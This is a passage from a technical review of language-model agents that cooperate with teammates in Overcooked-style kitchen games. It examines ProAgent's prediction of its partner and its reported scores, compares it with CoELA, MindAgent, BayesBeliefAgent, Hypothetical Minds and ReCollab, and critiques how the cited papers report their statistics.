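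To make the correction, ProAgent has to recognise its teammate's skill from its effects, because she doesn't announce what she is doing. If she had empty hands and now holds an onion, she must have picked one up. This is harder over longer intervals, because she may finish one skill and start another while ProAgent is still busy with its own. The code then has to select which of her skills to compare with the prediction.

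ProAgent's belief about its teammate's intention is a single skill with no probability attached, whereas Bayesian methods spread belief over several possible intentions. ProAgent can record that its teammate will probably fetch an onion but might fetch a dish only in the free text of its analysis. Correcting the belief changes the text in later prompts, not the language model itself. This correction happens only with the third level of prompt, so the main experiments did not use it.

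### A worked example

The following scene is hypothetical. ProAgent controls Player 0 in Cramped Room, which has one pot, and uses the full prompt with its most recent record in memory. The pot needs one more onion, and the teammate is already carrying one. The scene follows the pseudocode version of the rules, which lets a player fetch a dish at any time.

| Step | Text state | Prediction for Player 1 | Plan for Player 0 |
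| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Player 0 holds nothing. Player 1 holds one onion. The pot has 2 onions. | `put_onion_in_pot()` | `pickup(dish)` |
| 2 | Player 0 holds one dish. Player 1 holds nothing. The pot has 2 onions. | `pickup(dish)` | `place_obj_on_counter()` |
| 3 | Player 0 holds nothing. Player 1 holds nothing. The pot has 2 onions. | `pickup(dish)` | `pickup(onion)` |

At step 1, ProAgent predicts that its teammate will add the last onion to the soup, so it fetches a dish. But the teammate usually serves, so she puts her onion on a counter to free her hands for a dish. When ProAgent next checks the kitchen, her hands are empty and the pot still has only two onions. Of the listed skills, only `place_obj_on_counter()` could have produced this change.

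ProAgent then corrects its record of step 1. Replacement changes the predicted skill to `place_obj_on_counter()`, while annotation keeps `put_onion_in_pot()` and marks it as wrong. In the conference version, ProAgent would store both the prediction and what the teammate did.

The correction does not affect the plan at step 2. ProAgent is holding a dish and no soup is cooking, so it cannot pick anything up or fill the dish. The prompt forbids waiting, so it has to put the dish down. The correction matters at step 3, where ProAgent can fetch either an onion or a dish. If it still has the evidence that its teammate abandoned her onion, it has reason to fetch one itself. Without that evidence, it might go back for the dish, assuming that an empty-handed cook will fetch the missing onion, as in the demonstrations. Because memory holds only one record, ProAgent has the evidence at step 3 only if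 the analysis or prediction from step 2 includes it.

A simple reactive agent would have fetched an onion at step 1 because the pot needed one. When its teammate put her onion down instead of adding it to the pot, the reactive agent would have been ready to complete the soup well before ProAgent. If she had added her onion as expected, the reactive agent would have had a spare onion. But the soup takes 20 timesteps to cook, which is plenty of time in such a small kitchen to put the onion down and fetch a dish, so the reactive agent might still have served the soup at the same time as ProAgent.

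Anticipating the teammate therefore gains little in this scene when the prediction is right, and loses time when it is wrong. It would help more in a kitchen where fetching a dish took longer than cooking, or where the agent could use the time saved to work on a second soup. A slightly better reactive agent could also have made ProAgent's first move without predicting anything, using only a rule to fetch a dish whenever it sees somebody carrying the last onion.

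The plain-English version of the rules makes the prediction at step 1 useless. It forbids fetching a dish until a soup is cooking, so a player with empty hands can only use `pickup(onion)`, which is what the simple reactive agent does anyway. The ban on waiting causes a similar problem under the pseudocode rules. If ProAgent correctly predicts its teammate's move and picks up the dish before the teammate reaches the pot, it has to put the dish down again.

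### What people supply by hand

Zhang and colleagues did not train or fine-tune the language model for Overcooked, but they gave ProAgent a lot of knowledge about the game. People wrote the list of skills, the requirements for each skill, the advice about soup and the demonstrations. They also wrote the code that describes the kitchen, checks plans, finds paths and makes random moves when the agent is stuck. A self-play agent starts with six basic moves and has to learn from rewards that onions belong in pots, which ProAgent is told before its first move.

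The language model may also have learned something about Overcooked from its training text, since the game had been public for several years by then. The prompt includes the game's name and an instruction to act as an assistant proficient in it.

The skills also simplify planning by limiting the player's options. A player holding soup has to deliver it, and a player holding an onion can only put it in a pot or on a counter. Most of the choice comes when the player's hands are empty, and even then there are only two things to pick up. Choosing among these options is much easier than choosing among six moves at each of 400 timesteps.

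ProAgent still doesn't need training partners. The same instructions can work with any teammate, and Zhang and colleagues used the same agent in all five kitchens without training it for any of them. But a new task would need new skills, requirements and code. People can describe a task once instead of producing a varied population of partners for it. How much work this saves depends on how easily they can describe the task.

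### Agents that talk to each other

ProAgent has to infer its teammate's intentions because the chefs cannot communicate. *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduces CoELA, an agent that can send messages. CoELA does household jobs such as collecting objects from several rooms in simulated homes. It usually sees only part of the home, so a teammate may know where an object is when CoELA does not.

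CoELA first builds a map from what it sees and updates its memory of the task, its teammate, and their past actions and messages. A language model, GPT-4 in the main version, then drafts the best message CoELA could send. Next, the model chooses between sending that message and carrying out one of the currently possible actions. This separate decision matters because sending a message takes time that the agent could spend working. As in ProAgent, ordinary code handles the movements.

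CoELA has less need for a verificator because it chooses from a list of actions that the code has already found to be possible. But people still have to write the code that produces the list. They also put two sample messages at the start of each conversation to encourage useful communication.

When CoELA worked with other AI agents, turning off messages caused no significant drop in performance, probably because the time they took offset much of the benefit of the information. Messages mattered more in a small study with eight people. Participants trusted the agent more when it sent messages (6.3 out of 7, compared with 4.7 when it didn't; p = 0.0003) and finished the tasks in fewer steps.

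Agents that can talk to their teammates still need to understand what those teammates are doing. In one failure, CoELA saw its partner holding an object and a container, and concluded that he did not know how to use the container. It sent him instructions while he was already putting the object inside, a message it could have skipped if it had better predicted his next action.

### One planner for the whole team

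A planner that controls every agent doesn't need to predict a teammate. *MindAgent* (Gong, Huang et al., 2023) used a language model as a dispatcher for two to four cooks in CuisineWorld, a text-based kitchen game. At each step, the dispatcher receives the state of the whole kitchen and gives every cook a command, such as to fetch an ingredient or turn on a blender. New orders keep arriving, and each expires if the team takes too long.

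Gong and colleagues write the dispatcher's task as an assignment problem:

maximise Σₚ Σᵢ Σₘ u_pim · v_pim

Here v_pim is 1 if cook i does part m of order p and 0 otherwise, and u_pim is the value of that assignment minus its cost. At most one cook can take each part, and the total time must stay within a limit. Because an exact solution would take too long to compute, the language model receives the goals and constraints in words and proposes the assignments.

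MindAgent's dispatcher assigns every cook a job, so it can send one for the onion and another for the dish. ProAgent chooses only its own job and has to predict its teammate's. If the prediction is wrong, both cooks may do the same job, or neither may do it.

MindAgent also depends on knowledge that people supply. Its prompt contains recipes, rules, hints and a demonstration, and code checks whether each command is possible. In one test with GPT-4 and two cooks, the full system completed an average of 76% of orders across five order arrival rates. It completed 71% without the hints. Without feedback from the game, it completed only 31% because it tended to repeat its mistakes. ProAgent's verificator serves a similar purpose, but it finds illegal actions before the chef attempts them.

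A central planner needs fewer calls to the language model than a team in which every agent has its own model, and its cooks cannot disagree. But it has to control the whole team. When 12 people played CuisineWorld alongside cooks controlled by the dispatcher, it could not direct the people, so it again had to plan around teammates it did not control. The people completed more orders with these cooks than alone (p < 0.001), but some felt sidelined when they played with several of them.

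### What silent inference gains and loses

An agent that infers its teammate's intentions without communicating can work with almost anyone, because the teammate doesn't need to understand language, follow a protocol or accept commands. This suits the agents that ProAgent is paired with in Overcooked, which can't send or read messages. It also saves the time that CoELA spends on communication.

ProAgent cannot ask its teammate a question when the evidence is unclear. It also can't say what it is about to do, so the teammate has to infer that from its behaviour. Both cooks may waste several steps before a wrong prediction is discovered, when a short message could have prevented the mistake.

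The problem is clearest when two copies of ProAgent work together. Suppose both have empty hands, the pot needs one onion, and each copy receives the same description of the scene from its own side. At temperature 0, the same model with the same prompt will usually give the same answer. Both copies may predict that the other will fetch the onion and go for a dish, or both may fetch an onion, leaving one over. A central planner could give them different jobs, and an agent that can talk could announce that it will take the dish. Without either, the copies can divide the work only if they see or remember different things.

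## What ProAgent's own experiments show

Zhang and colleagues compared ProAgent with five trained agents: self-play, population-based training (PBT), FCP, MEP and COLE. They downloaded all five from a public collection. PBT trains a group of agents together and replaces the weakest with altered copies of the strongest.

ProAgent's experiments paired the six algorithms in every possible combination, including each with itself. The two starting positions, Player 0 and Player 1, can differ greatly, so each algorithm played in both, which gave 36 ordered pairs. Each pair played five episodes of 400 timesteps in each of the five original kitchens. An algorithm's score in a position is its average with the other five algorithms.

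### Scores with trained partners

The table compares ProAgent with whichever trained agent did best in the same kitchen and position. The figures after ± show how much the scores varied.

| Kitchen | Position | ProAgent | Best trained agent | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | Player 0 | 197.3 ± 6.1 | 196.3 ± 16.8 (FCP) | +1.0 |
| Cramped Room | Player 1 | 194.2 ± 10.5 | 196.0 ± 11.9 (FCP) | −1.8 |
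| Asymmetric Advantages | Player 0 | 228.7 ± 23.0 | 201.3 ± 34.5 (COLE) | +27.4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Player 1 | 229.8 ± 21.9 | 184.0 ± 41.8 (MEP) | +45.8 |
| Coordination Ring | Player 0 | 175.3 ± 29.0 | 168.8 ± 26.1 (COLE) | +6.5 |
| Coordination Ring | Player 1 | 183.0 ± 31.7 | 159.3 ± 25.3 (MEP) | +23.7 |
| Forced Coordination | Player 0 | 49.7 ± 33.1 | 44.7 ± 36.4 (FCP) | +5.0 |
| Forced Coordination | Player 1 | 31.0 ± 33.9 | 61.7 ± 46.0 (PBT) | −30.7 |
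| Counter Circuit | Player 0 | 126.3 ± 32.3 | 95.5 ± 25.2 (COLE) | +30.8 |
| Counter Circuit | Player 1 | 128.5 ± 28.1 | 100.8 ± 31.1 (COLE) | +27.7 |

ProAgent came first in all five kitchens as Player 0 and in three as Player 1. Some of the leads were tiny, such as one point in Cramped Room, which amounts to one extra soup every 20 episodes. Across all ten combinations of kitchen and player position, ProAgent averaged 154 points, 18% more than the 130 averaged by COLE, the best of the trained agents overall.

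ProAgent's worst result was as Player 1 in Forced Coordination, where it scored 31.0. The paper's text mentions only that it lost to PBT, but COLE (57.3), MEP (39.3) and FCP (32.2) also scored higher, although FCP's lead is negligible. Only the self-play agent scored lower, with 30.2.

In this kitchen, Player 1 has the onions and dishes and Player 0 has the pots, so as Player 1, ProAgent could only put things on the counter and rely on its partner to cook. The trained agents had conventions for passing items. An earlier version of the paper describes two FCP agents that always passed onions over the first counter and dishes over the third, and two MEP agents that passed everything over the first. ProAgent could not follow or even describe such a convention, because its planner ignores locations and its skill `place_obj_on_counter()` doesn't specify a counter. When FCP was the cook, it left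 onions out of the pots, and Zhang and colleagues could not find a reason. Perhaps ProAgent had put the onions where FCP never picked anything up.

ProAgent had no overall advantage over COLE in Forced Coordination, the one kitchen where neither chef can make soup alone. Averaged over both positions, ProAgent scored 40.4 and COLE scored 40.7.

Two later papers report much the same pattern. *REVECA* (2024), which introduces a language-model agent for household tasks, ran a similar tournament with ProAgent on GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model. ProAgent again beat every trained agent in Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit, and again did badly in the second position in Forced Coordination, scoring 40.0 against PBT's 91.4. But in Cramped Room it scored lower than most of the trained agents. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree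 for Human-AI Collaboration*, also found that ProAgent had a clear lead only in Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit.

### How far to trust the averages

ProAgent's average covers five trained partners, while FCP's covers four trained partners and ProAgent. This can affect the comparison because some partners are much easier to work with than others. *CausalPlan* (2025) reports that in Cramped Room, an agent using ProAgent's prompts on Llama-8B, a small open model, scored 66.7 with a PBT partner and 180.0 with an FCP partner. Without the FCP partner, its average would have been 93 instead of 111.

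Comparing scores within a single row can therefore be unfair. As Player 1 in Forced Coordination, PBT had partners that included ProAgent, the best Player 0 in that kitchen, while ProAgent's partners included PBT, the second-worst Player 0. This difference could explain some of the 30.7-point gap, but it could explain all of it only if the scores of those two pairings differed by more than 150 points.

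Averaging over both positions removes the problem. Write J(A, B) for the score when A is Player 0 and B is Player 1. The games between A and B then count equally towards both averages and cancel when we subtract one from the other:

mean(A) − mean(B) = (1/10) Σ_C [ J(A, C) + J(C, A) − J(B, C) − J(C, B) ]

Here C stands for each of the four partners that A and B have in common. By this measure, ProAgent led the highest-scoring trained agent by 46 points in Asymmetric Advantages, 29 in Counter Circuit and 16 in Coordination Ring. In the other two kitchens, it was less than half a point behind.

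The spreads are wide, and the paper mislabels them as standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average. When scores can't fall below zero, the standard error can't exceed the average, but one of ProAgent's results is 31.0 ± 33.9. The figures must therefore be standard deviations, which measure how much individual results vary. If they describe the variation between partners, a rough calculation puts only one of the ten differences at more than twice its standard error, the one for Player 1 in Asymmetric Advantages. A partner-by-partner comparison would be more sensitive. The best reason to believe in the leads in Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit is that they appear in both positions and in later tests.

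The number of games is also uncertain. The conference version gives five episodes per pair and the earlier version ten, yet their tables are identical. Each soup earns 20 points, so an average over five partners must be a multiple of 0.8 with five episodes each, or of 0.4 with ten. ProAgent's average of 197.3 is a multiple of neither, so neither episode count fits. All 60 averages in the full table look like the sum of six whole numbers divided by six, so there may have been a sixth partner, perhaps the human proxy. If every algorithm played with that partner, it would not bias the comparison over both positions.

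ProAgent needed no training partners, but its results still depended on its teammate. If it adapts well to whoever it meets, as claimed, its scores should be fairly similar across partners, apart from differences in the partners' own ability. Its scores varied the least of the six in Cramped Room, but the most in Coordination Ring, in both positions.

### Scores with human proxies

Zhang and colleagues also paired each algorithm with five human proxies. ProAgent scored higher than the trained agents in four of the five kitchens. On average, it beat COLE, the strongest earlier method, by more than 10%, according to their abstract.

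The tests in *REVECA* support ProAgent's overall advantage. Averaged over kitchens and positions, ProAgent scored 137 with human proxies, 24% more than COLE's 111. Zhang and colleagues had singled out ProAgent's performance as Player 0 in Forced Coordination and reported that its starting position made almost no difference, but in *REVECA* it scored 24 in the first position in that kitchen, less than any other agent, and 88 in the second. The different language model or different proxies might explain the change.

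Zhang and colleagues used proxies because they could not easily collect data from people. Zhao and colleagues had tested MEP with real players, but the ProAgent paper includes no such test. Unlike these proxies, a person can learn about a partner during the game. She might notice that ProAgent never fetches dishes and take over that job, or she might misread its actions and get in its way. The simulated game also pauses while the language model writes its answer, but in a real-time game a person would see the chef stand still during that time.

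Zhang and colleagues take the results with proxies as a sign that ProAgent prefers rational teammates and actively tries to understand them. But a rational partner makes almost any agent's job easier. If a partner brings onions when the pot needs them, the team's score rises whether or not the agent anticipated the delivery.

### Reasoning, prediction and checking

Zhang and colleagues tested prediction most directly by changing what the model had to write before acting. They ran this test only in Cramped Room.

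| What the model wrote | Score | Soups per episode | Gain over the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan only | 100 | 5.0 | |
| Analysis and plan | 184 | 9.2 | +84 |
| Analysis, prediction of the teammate and plan | 204 | 10.2 | +20 |

Of the 104-point gain, 81% came with the analysis and 19% with the prediction. If these figures are taken at face value, general reasoning about the scene produced most of the improvement, and predicting the teammate added one soup per episode.

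Some of the 84 points may come from anticipation, because an analysis can include a guess about the teammate, as it does in the published demonstrations. Some of the 20 may have nothing to do with the teammate, because the longest prompt has the model write an extra line before it chooses, and more intermediate text can by itself improve a model's answer. The researchers could have checked this by asking for an extra line about something else, such as what each pot still needs.

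The ProAgent paper also reports a single score for each prompt, with no measure of spread. The prompt with analysis but no prediction scored 184 in this test, but the same kind of prompt averaged 197.3 and 194.2 in the same kitchen in the tournament. Something other than the prompt, perhaps the choice of partners, must have changed the score by 10 to 13 points, which is more than half of the apparent benefit of prediction.

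Cramped Room is also unlikely to show that benefit, because knowing the teammate's next move saves little time there, as in the worked example. Prediction might help more in Counter Circuit, where a wasted trip is longer. It might also hurt performance there if the model predicts sensible behaviour from a partner that follows an odd convention.

The main experiments used the prompt without a prediction, so ProAgent's leads in Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit can't be evidence that explicit prediction helps. If anything, they show how well a language model can do with little more than an analysis of the current scene. The full agent might have scored higher, but Zhang and colleagues tested it in only one kitchen.

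In another test, the researchers removed the verificator, which catches impossible plans, and ProAgent's success rate over 100 steps fell to 20%. At temperature 0, if a plan fails and nothing in the kitchen changes, the model may keep trying the same impossible skill. A single mistake could therefore use up dozens of steps, so the model did not necessarily choose badly in 80% of situations. The test shows that ProAgent badly needed feedback on its own actions, but not whether it understood its teammate's.

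### Adapting without anticipating

An agent can cooperate well with strangers without predicting what they will do. ProAgent's controller goes round a blocking teammate as it would any other obstacle, and its random moves can break a deadlock. In the earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues explain that the controller also turned an instruction to pause into random movement, which kept the chef from standing in front of both pots.

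These rules may account for much of the lead in Counter Circuit, where two chefs in a narrow passage easily get stuck. They can't explain the lead in Asymmetric Advantages, where the chefs work in separate halves and never block each other. That lead more likely comes from the list ProAgent receives of what every pot contains. Unlike the self-play agents that used only the top pot, ProAgent can react to the present state and serve whichever soup is ready. Each chef in that kitchen can also make soup alone, so an agent can do well largely by cooking competently.

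Zhang and colleagues' examples of good teamwork don't require prediction either. In one, the first pot was cooking and the second needed an onion. ProAgent added the onion and then fetched a dish so it could serve the first soup as soon as it was done. This was efficient, but a cook working alone would have done the same. Their other examples are a detour around a teammate and a quick recovery from a failed plan.

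The tournament shows that GPT-3.5, given hand-written skills and a path-finding program, could match or beat five trained agents in most of these kitchens when paired with partners it had never met. That is notable for a system with no practice in the game. The language model's own contribution is harder to judge, because the trained agents had to choose every move and ProAgent did not. Zhang and colleagues used Greedy, a rule-based cook included in the game's software, as the partner when they compared language models, but their main table doesn't include it as a competitor. Testing a rule-based cook with the same skills, checks and controller as ProAgent would have shown how much of the score comes from the ordinary code.

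A test of anticipation would also need to evaluate the predictions. The researchers could have compared each predicted skill with what the teammate did next, and counted how often a correct prediction led to a better choice. They could also have replaced the predictions with ones from unrelated scenes. If the score stayed at 204, the benefit would have come from the extra writing, and if it dropped, ProAgent must have been using what it predicted.

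## Tracking a teammate's plan and changing one's own in time

An agent can predict its teammate's actions correctly and still fail to act on the prediction. Suppose a cook is crossing the kitchen to fetch the last onion they need when her teammate, who had been serving, picks one up. The cook may notice at once and still finish her trip because she had already decided to make it. ProAgent behaves this way by design, since its language model cannot choose a new skill until the current one ends. A more accurate prediction would not help before then, because the agent has no way to decide to stop.

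### Knowing and acting

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) call the ability to predict what others do *literal theory of mind*, and the ability to adapt to them *functional theory of mind*. They measure literal theory of mind by how often a model predicts its partner's action correctly, and functional theory of mind by the model's regret relative to the best response to that partner.

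The simplest test is 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always makes the same choice. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. A player who chooses at random scores 0 on average, so their regret is 1 per round.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
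| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama-2 nearly always predicted the opponent's next move correctly, yet it played almost at random. The predictions came from a separate prompt, so the model may not have made any when choosing its own move. To check this, Riemer and colleagues gave a later model, Llama-3 70B, the opponent's next move. Its regret was still 0.24, about three times that of the simple program.

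These models are old, and the distilled DeepSeek model, which had learned to reason at length before answering, played almost perfectly even though it predicted poorly. It was less reliable with partners that responded to its moves. Against one such partner, its regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors rose to 0.91, though it did very well with a similar partner in a coordination game.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this mismatch the knowing-doing gap, and newer models still show it in some tasks. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on household tasks in which each agent has private information and can send only a few messages. On the hard tasks, no model completed any task in all three attempts, yet the models correctly answered an average of 45% of questions about what their teammates knew. Scoring explains part of this gap, because the 45%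 is an average over single attempts. GPT-5.4 scored 15% on the questions when it had to answer correctly in all three attempts. The researchers also generated the hard tasks mainly from examples that leading models had failed. On the standard tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both completing tasks and answering questions, and Gemini-Pro scored higher on completing tasks (39.2%) than on answering questions (27.5%).

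The gap therefore depends on the task, and also on the model. *DialToM* (2026) reports a gap between inference and action in conversations for all 14 models tested, but the gap was far smaller for Gemini 3 Pro than for DeepSeek V3.

### How BayesBeliefAgent decides to interrupt itself

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) introduces BayesBeliefAgent, which can abandon a skill partway through. A language model chooses the skills, as in ProAgent. Ordinary probability calculations estimate what the teammate is doing and determine when to call the language model early.

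The agent's belief gives a probability to each skill on a list that people wrote. Whenever the teammate finishes a skill, the belief starts afresh from the number of times she has completed each one, C(k), with 1 added so that no skill starts at zero:

b(k) = (C(k) + 1) / Σⱼ (C(j) + 1)

If there are six skills and the teammate has washed plates three times and boiled rice once, the belief that she will wash plates next starts at (3 + 1)/(4 + 6) = 0.4.

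Each move she makes then changes the belief by Bayes' rule:

b_new(k) = L(a | k) · b(k) / Σⱼ L(a | j) · b(j)

L(a | k) is the *likelihood*, the probability that a teammate carrying out skill k would make move a. The agent has no information about how its teammate chooses her moves, so it uses its own controller to estimate how likely it would be to make that move itself when carrying out k. A teammate who takes an unusual route can therefore appear to have changed her plan.

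In an invented example, the agent believes its teammate is probably fetching an onion, but she takes two steps towards the dishes.

| | Fetching an onion | Fetching a dish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief before the first step | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood of a step towards the dishes | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Belief × likelihood | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Belief after one step | 0.08/0.22 = 0.36 | 0.14/0.22 = 0.64 |
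| Belief after two steps | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Before each belief update, BayesBeliefAgent multiplies together the likelihoods of the teammate's recent moves under the currently most likely skill, and replans if the product falls below a threshold. If her earlier moves fitted "onion" almost perfectly, the product after the first step towards the dishes is about 0.1, so a threshold of 0.2 triggers replanning at that step. A rule that replanned when the belief in "onion" fell below 0.2 would trigger only after the second step. The test has to come before the update, because afterwards "dish" is the most likely skill, and a step towards the dishes no longer contradicts it.

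A single odd move may only be a detour, so the agent interrupts itself only if four more conditions hold:

- The same skill has been the most likely one for three updates in a row.
- The belief in that skill was at least 0.65.
- The agent is in the middle of a skill of its own.
- At least six steps have passed since the last interruption.

The belief of 0.8 in the example is high enough, so if the other conditions also hold, the language model receives the updated belief and chooses again from the skills currently possible.

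Goel and colleagues set the threshold much lower, at 0.04, so one step with a likelihood of 0.1 would not trigger it. By the second step the most likely skill would have changed to "dish", and the first condition would rule out an interruption at that step and the next. So the agent can be slow to act on a belief even when it changes that belief quickly.

Because the agent multiplies likelihoods, whether the product falls below the threshold also depends on how many moves it counts, up to ten. Ten unsurprising moves with a likelihood of 0.7 each give a product of about 0.03, which is below the threshold. The real agent rarely interrupted itself, so its likelihoods for expected moves must usually have been closer to 1.

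### What interruption achieved

Goel and colleagues tested the agent in Burrito, an extension of Overcooked in which two cooks grill meat or mushrooms, boil rice, wash plates and assemble burritos. Episodes last 2,400 steps, and the three kitchens are called Open, Ring and Forced Coordination. The 12 test partners had learned with extra rewards or penalties for particular jobs, much like the partners in HSP. Four varied in their preference for plating and washing up, four in their preference for chopping and cooking rice, and four in their preference for fetching mushrooms and rice. Each partner's preferences stayed fixed, so the changes of plan that the agent had to detect were mostly ordinary switches between jobs.

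The main measure is the *belief-action gap*, which is how often the agent chooses or continues a skill that does not complement its teammate's, counting only decisions where it has correctly estimated the teammate's skill. The table compares BayesBeliefAgent with ProAgent, both using GPT-4o.

| Measure | Open | Ring | Forced Coordination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct estimates of the teammate's skill | 79% vs 78% | 71% vs 71% | 61% vs 60% |
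| Belief-action gap | 20% vs 41% | 28% vs 38% | 42% vs 47% |
| Complementary skill within three steps of a contradiction | 66% vs 39% | 54% vs 43% | 31% vs 26% |
| Both cooks doing the same job | 15% vs 30% | 23% vs 30% | 37% vs 41% |

The two agents were equally good at recognising what their teammate was doing, but BayesBeliefAgent made better use of it, especially in Open.

A fixed table that people wrote in advance defines which actions are complementary, regardless of the state of the kitchen. Under its rules, it is a mistake for an agent to serve a finished burrito while its teammate prepares meat. It is also a mistake for two agents to both boil rice, even if two orders need it.

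It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from interruptions. BayesBeliefAgent interrupted itself only twice per episode in Open with the plating partners, where the gap fell from 43% to 17%. Skills time out after 30 steps, so an episode contains at least 80 decisions, and a fall of that size means at least 15 of them turned out differently. Two interruptions could account for this only if each affected many later decisions. Goel and colleagues also report the same gap figures for ProAgent in one comparison and for BayesBeliefAgent without interruptions in another, so it is unclear whether differences in the prompts contributed.

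Their rewards separate the two uses of the belief more clearly. With the same partners in Open, the full agent scored 1,533. It scored 1,405 when it used the belief only to trigger interruptions, 1,190 when the belief appeared only in the prompt, and 1,080 with no belief at all. Interrupting at the right time therefore raised the score more than telling the language model what the teammate was doing. The version with no belief still beat ProAgent, which scored 732, so over 40% of the full agent's lead over ProAgent came from something other than the belief.

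The scores also vary a lot between runs. Adding interruptions to an agent whose prompt already included the belief raised the reward by 343 points in this setting, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 to 601. The only other setting where the interval excluded zero was Open with the fetching partners.

#### Fewer interruptions for a similar reward

An agent could also avoid outdated plans by replanning constantly. Goel and colleagues compared their test for contradictions with three simpler triggers: replanning every ten steps, replanning whenever the partner finished a skill or picked up a relevant item, and asking a second language model whether to replan. The table gives the reward, with interruptions per episode in brackets.

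| Kitchen and partners | Contradiction | Every ten steps | Partner's visible actions | Second language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open, plating | 1,533 (2) | 1,490 (43) | 1,510 (169) | 1,480 (119) |
| Open, cooking | 337 (2) | 515 (15) | 304 (50) | 403 (34) |
| Open, fetching | 1,420 (3) | 1,395 (51) | 1,370 (115) | 1,400 (98) |
| Ring, plating | 663 (2) | 695 (67) | 629 (107) | 721 (97) |
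| Ring, cooking | 231 (8) | 218 (76) | 202 (88) | 201 (111) |
| Ring, fetching | 506 (9) | 416 (53) | 455 (111) | 558 (103) |

No trigger consistently earns more reward than the others, so the advantage of testing for contradictions is that it needs far fewer interruptions. It reduces language-model calls by less than these counts suggest, because every version of the agent also has to plan whenever a skill ends, which happens dozens of times per episode.

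The agent gained little with the cooking partners. In Open, it scored 337 with them, while ProAgent scored 388. In Ring, it did slightly better without interruptions. In Forced Coordination, it never averaged more than 18 points with any group of partners, and it interrupted itself less than once per episode. All the language-model agents scored close to zero there, and better timing doesn't help an agent that rarely finds a workable plan. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 did not consistently help.

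Trained agents were still stronger overall. GAMMA, the method from *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, and TALENTS, which identifies which of several learned strategies its partner is following, both beat BayesBeliefAgent in seven of the nine settings. The exceptions were Open with the plating partner and Open with the fetching partner.

### Other ways to form the belief

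BayesBeliefAgent can recognise only the skills on its list. Other researchers have tried descriptions of a teammate that are more open-ended or stay useful for longer. *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) has a language model write guesses about the teammate's strategy. *RECOLLAB* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) sorts teammates into known types. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) introduces CE-CM, a method that estimates what a teammate is able to do.

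| Agent | What it estimates | What it needs beforehand | When the estimate can change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BayesBeliefAgent | The teammate's current skill | A list of skills, and a controller that gives the likely moves for each | After every move |
| Hypothetical Minds | The teammate's strategy, in words | The rules of the game and the kind of behaviour to predict | Whenever the agent checks a prediction |
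| ReCollab | Which of five types the teammate belongs to | Labelled recordings of each type, and a trained best response to each | Once, after 20 steps |
| CE-CM | Which actions the teammate can perform | The goal, the rewards, a list of abilities and a planner for both agents | After each completed task |

#### Hypotheses in words

In Hypothetical Minds, a hypothesis might be that the teammate leaves all the serving to others. The language model uses each hypothesis to predict what the teammate will do next, and the agent adjusts the hypothesis's value V accordingly:

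V ← V + 0.3 · (r − V)

Here r is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. Once a hypothesis exceeds 0.7, the agent plans around it and stops generating new ones. A hypothesis that starts at zero passes this threshold after four correct predictions in a row, which bring V to 0.76. One wrong prediction then lowers it to 0.23, and even a hypothesis at the maximum value of 1 would fall to 0.4. The agent therefore drops a hypothesis at the first mistake. This is useful if the teammate has changed strategy, but wasteful if she did something unusual once.

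Cross and colleagues tested the agent in a divided kitchen with partners of varying competence. With a skilled partner it scored 628, compared with 403 for the best of three other language-model agents. Its lead was much smaller with a semi-skilled partner (499 against 456) and an unhelpful one (427 against 398), and those differences are well within the variation between episodes. An accurate description of a teammate who contributes nothing is of little use to an agent that has to do all the work anyway.

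The method is also expensive. An episode of 1,000 steps in another of their games cost about $10 with GPT-4. In Burrito, Goel and colleagues' adapted version scored lower than ProAgent in Open with all three groups of partners, so its success in one kitchen did not carry over to a more complicated one.

#### Known types and retrieved examples

ReCollab observes its teammate for 20 steps and summarises what the teammate did, such as how long it stood near the plates. It then retrieves the most similar recordings from its collection, and GPT-5 uses them to classify the teammate as one of five types, such as a partner that concentrates on serving. For the rest of the episode, the agent follows the policy trained for that type.

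Accuracy depends heavily on the retrieved examples. In Coordination Ring, GPT-5 identified 96% of teammates correctly with them and 35% without. The language model itself may matter less. Logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, used the same summaries and was more accurate than ReCollab in Cramped Room (96% against 92%), but less accurate in Coordination Ring (81%) and Asymmetric Advantages (69% against 77%). It still led to higher team scores in two of the three kitchens.

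Even a correct classification did not guarantee a good score. In Coordination Ring, ReCollab averaged 146 points, while an agent that knew its teammate's type from the start averaged 188. The 20 steps ReCollab spends watching its teammate are only 5% of the episode, but Wallace and colleagues suggest that a pair can get stuck in poor habits in that time. Watching for only five steps made the classification little better than guessing, and watching for more than 20 lowered the score.

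Because ReCollab chooses only once, it can't respond if the teammate later takes on a different job. It also can't detect a teammate who fits none of its five types. Ni and colleagues' specialist-based agent keeps revising its choice during the game, so it can respond to a change of job, but it can't detect a teammate who fits none of its known types either.

#### What the teammate is able to do

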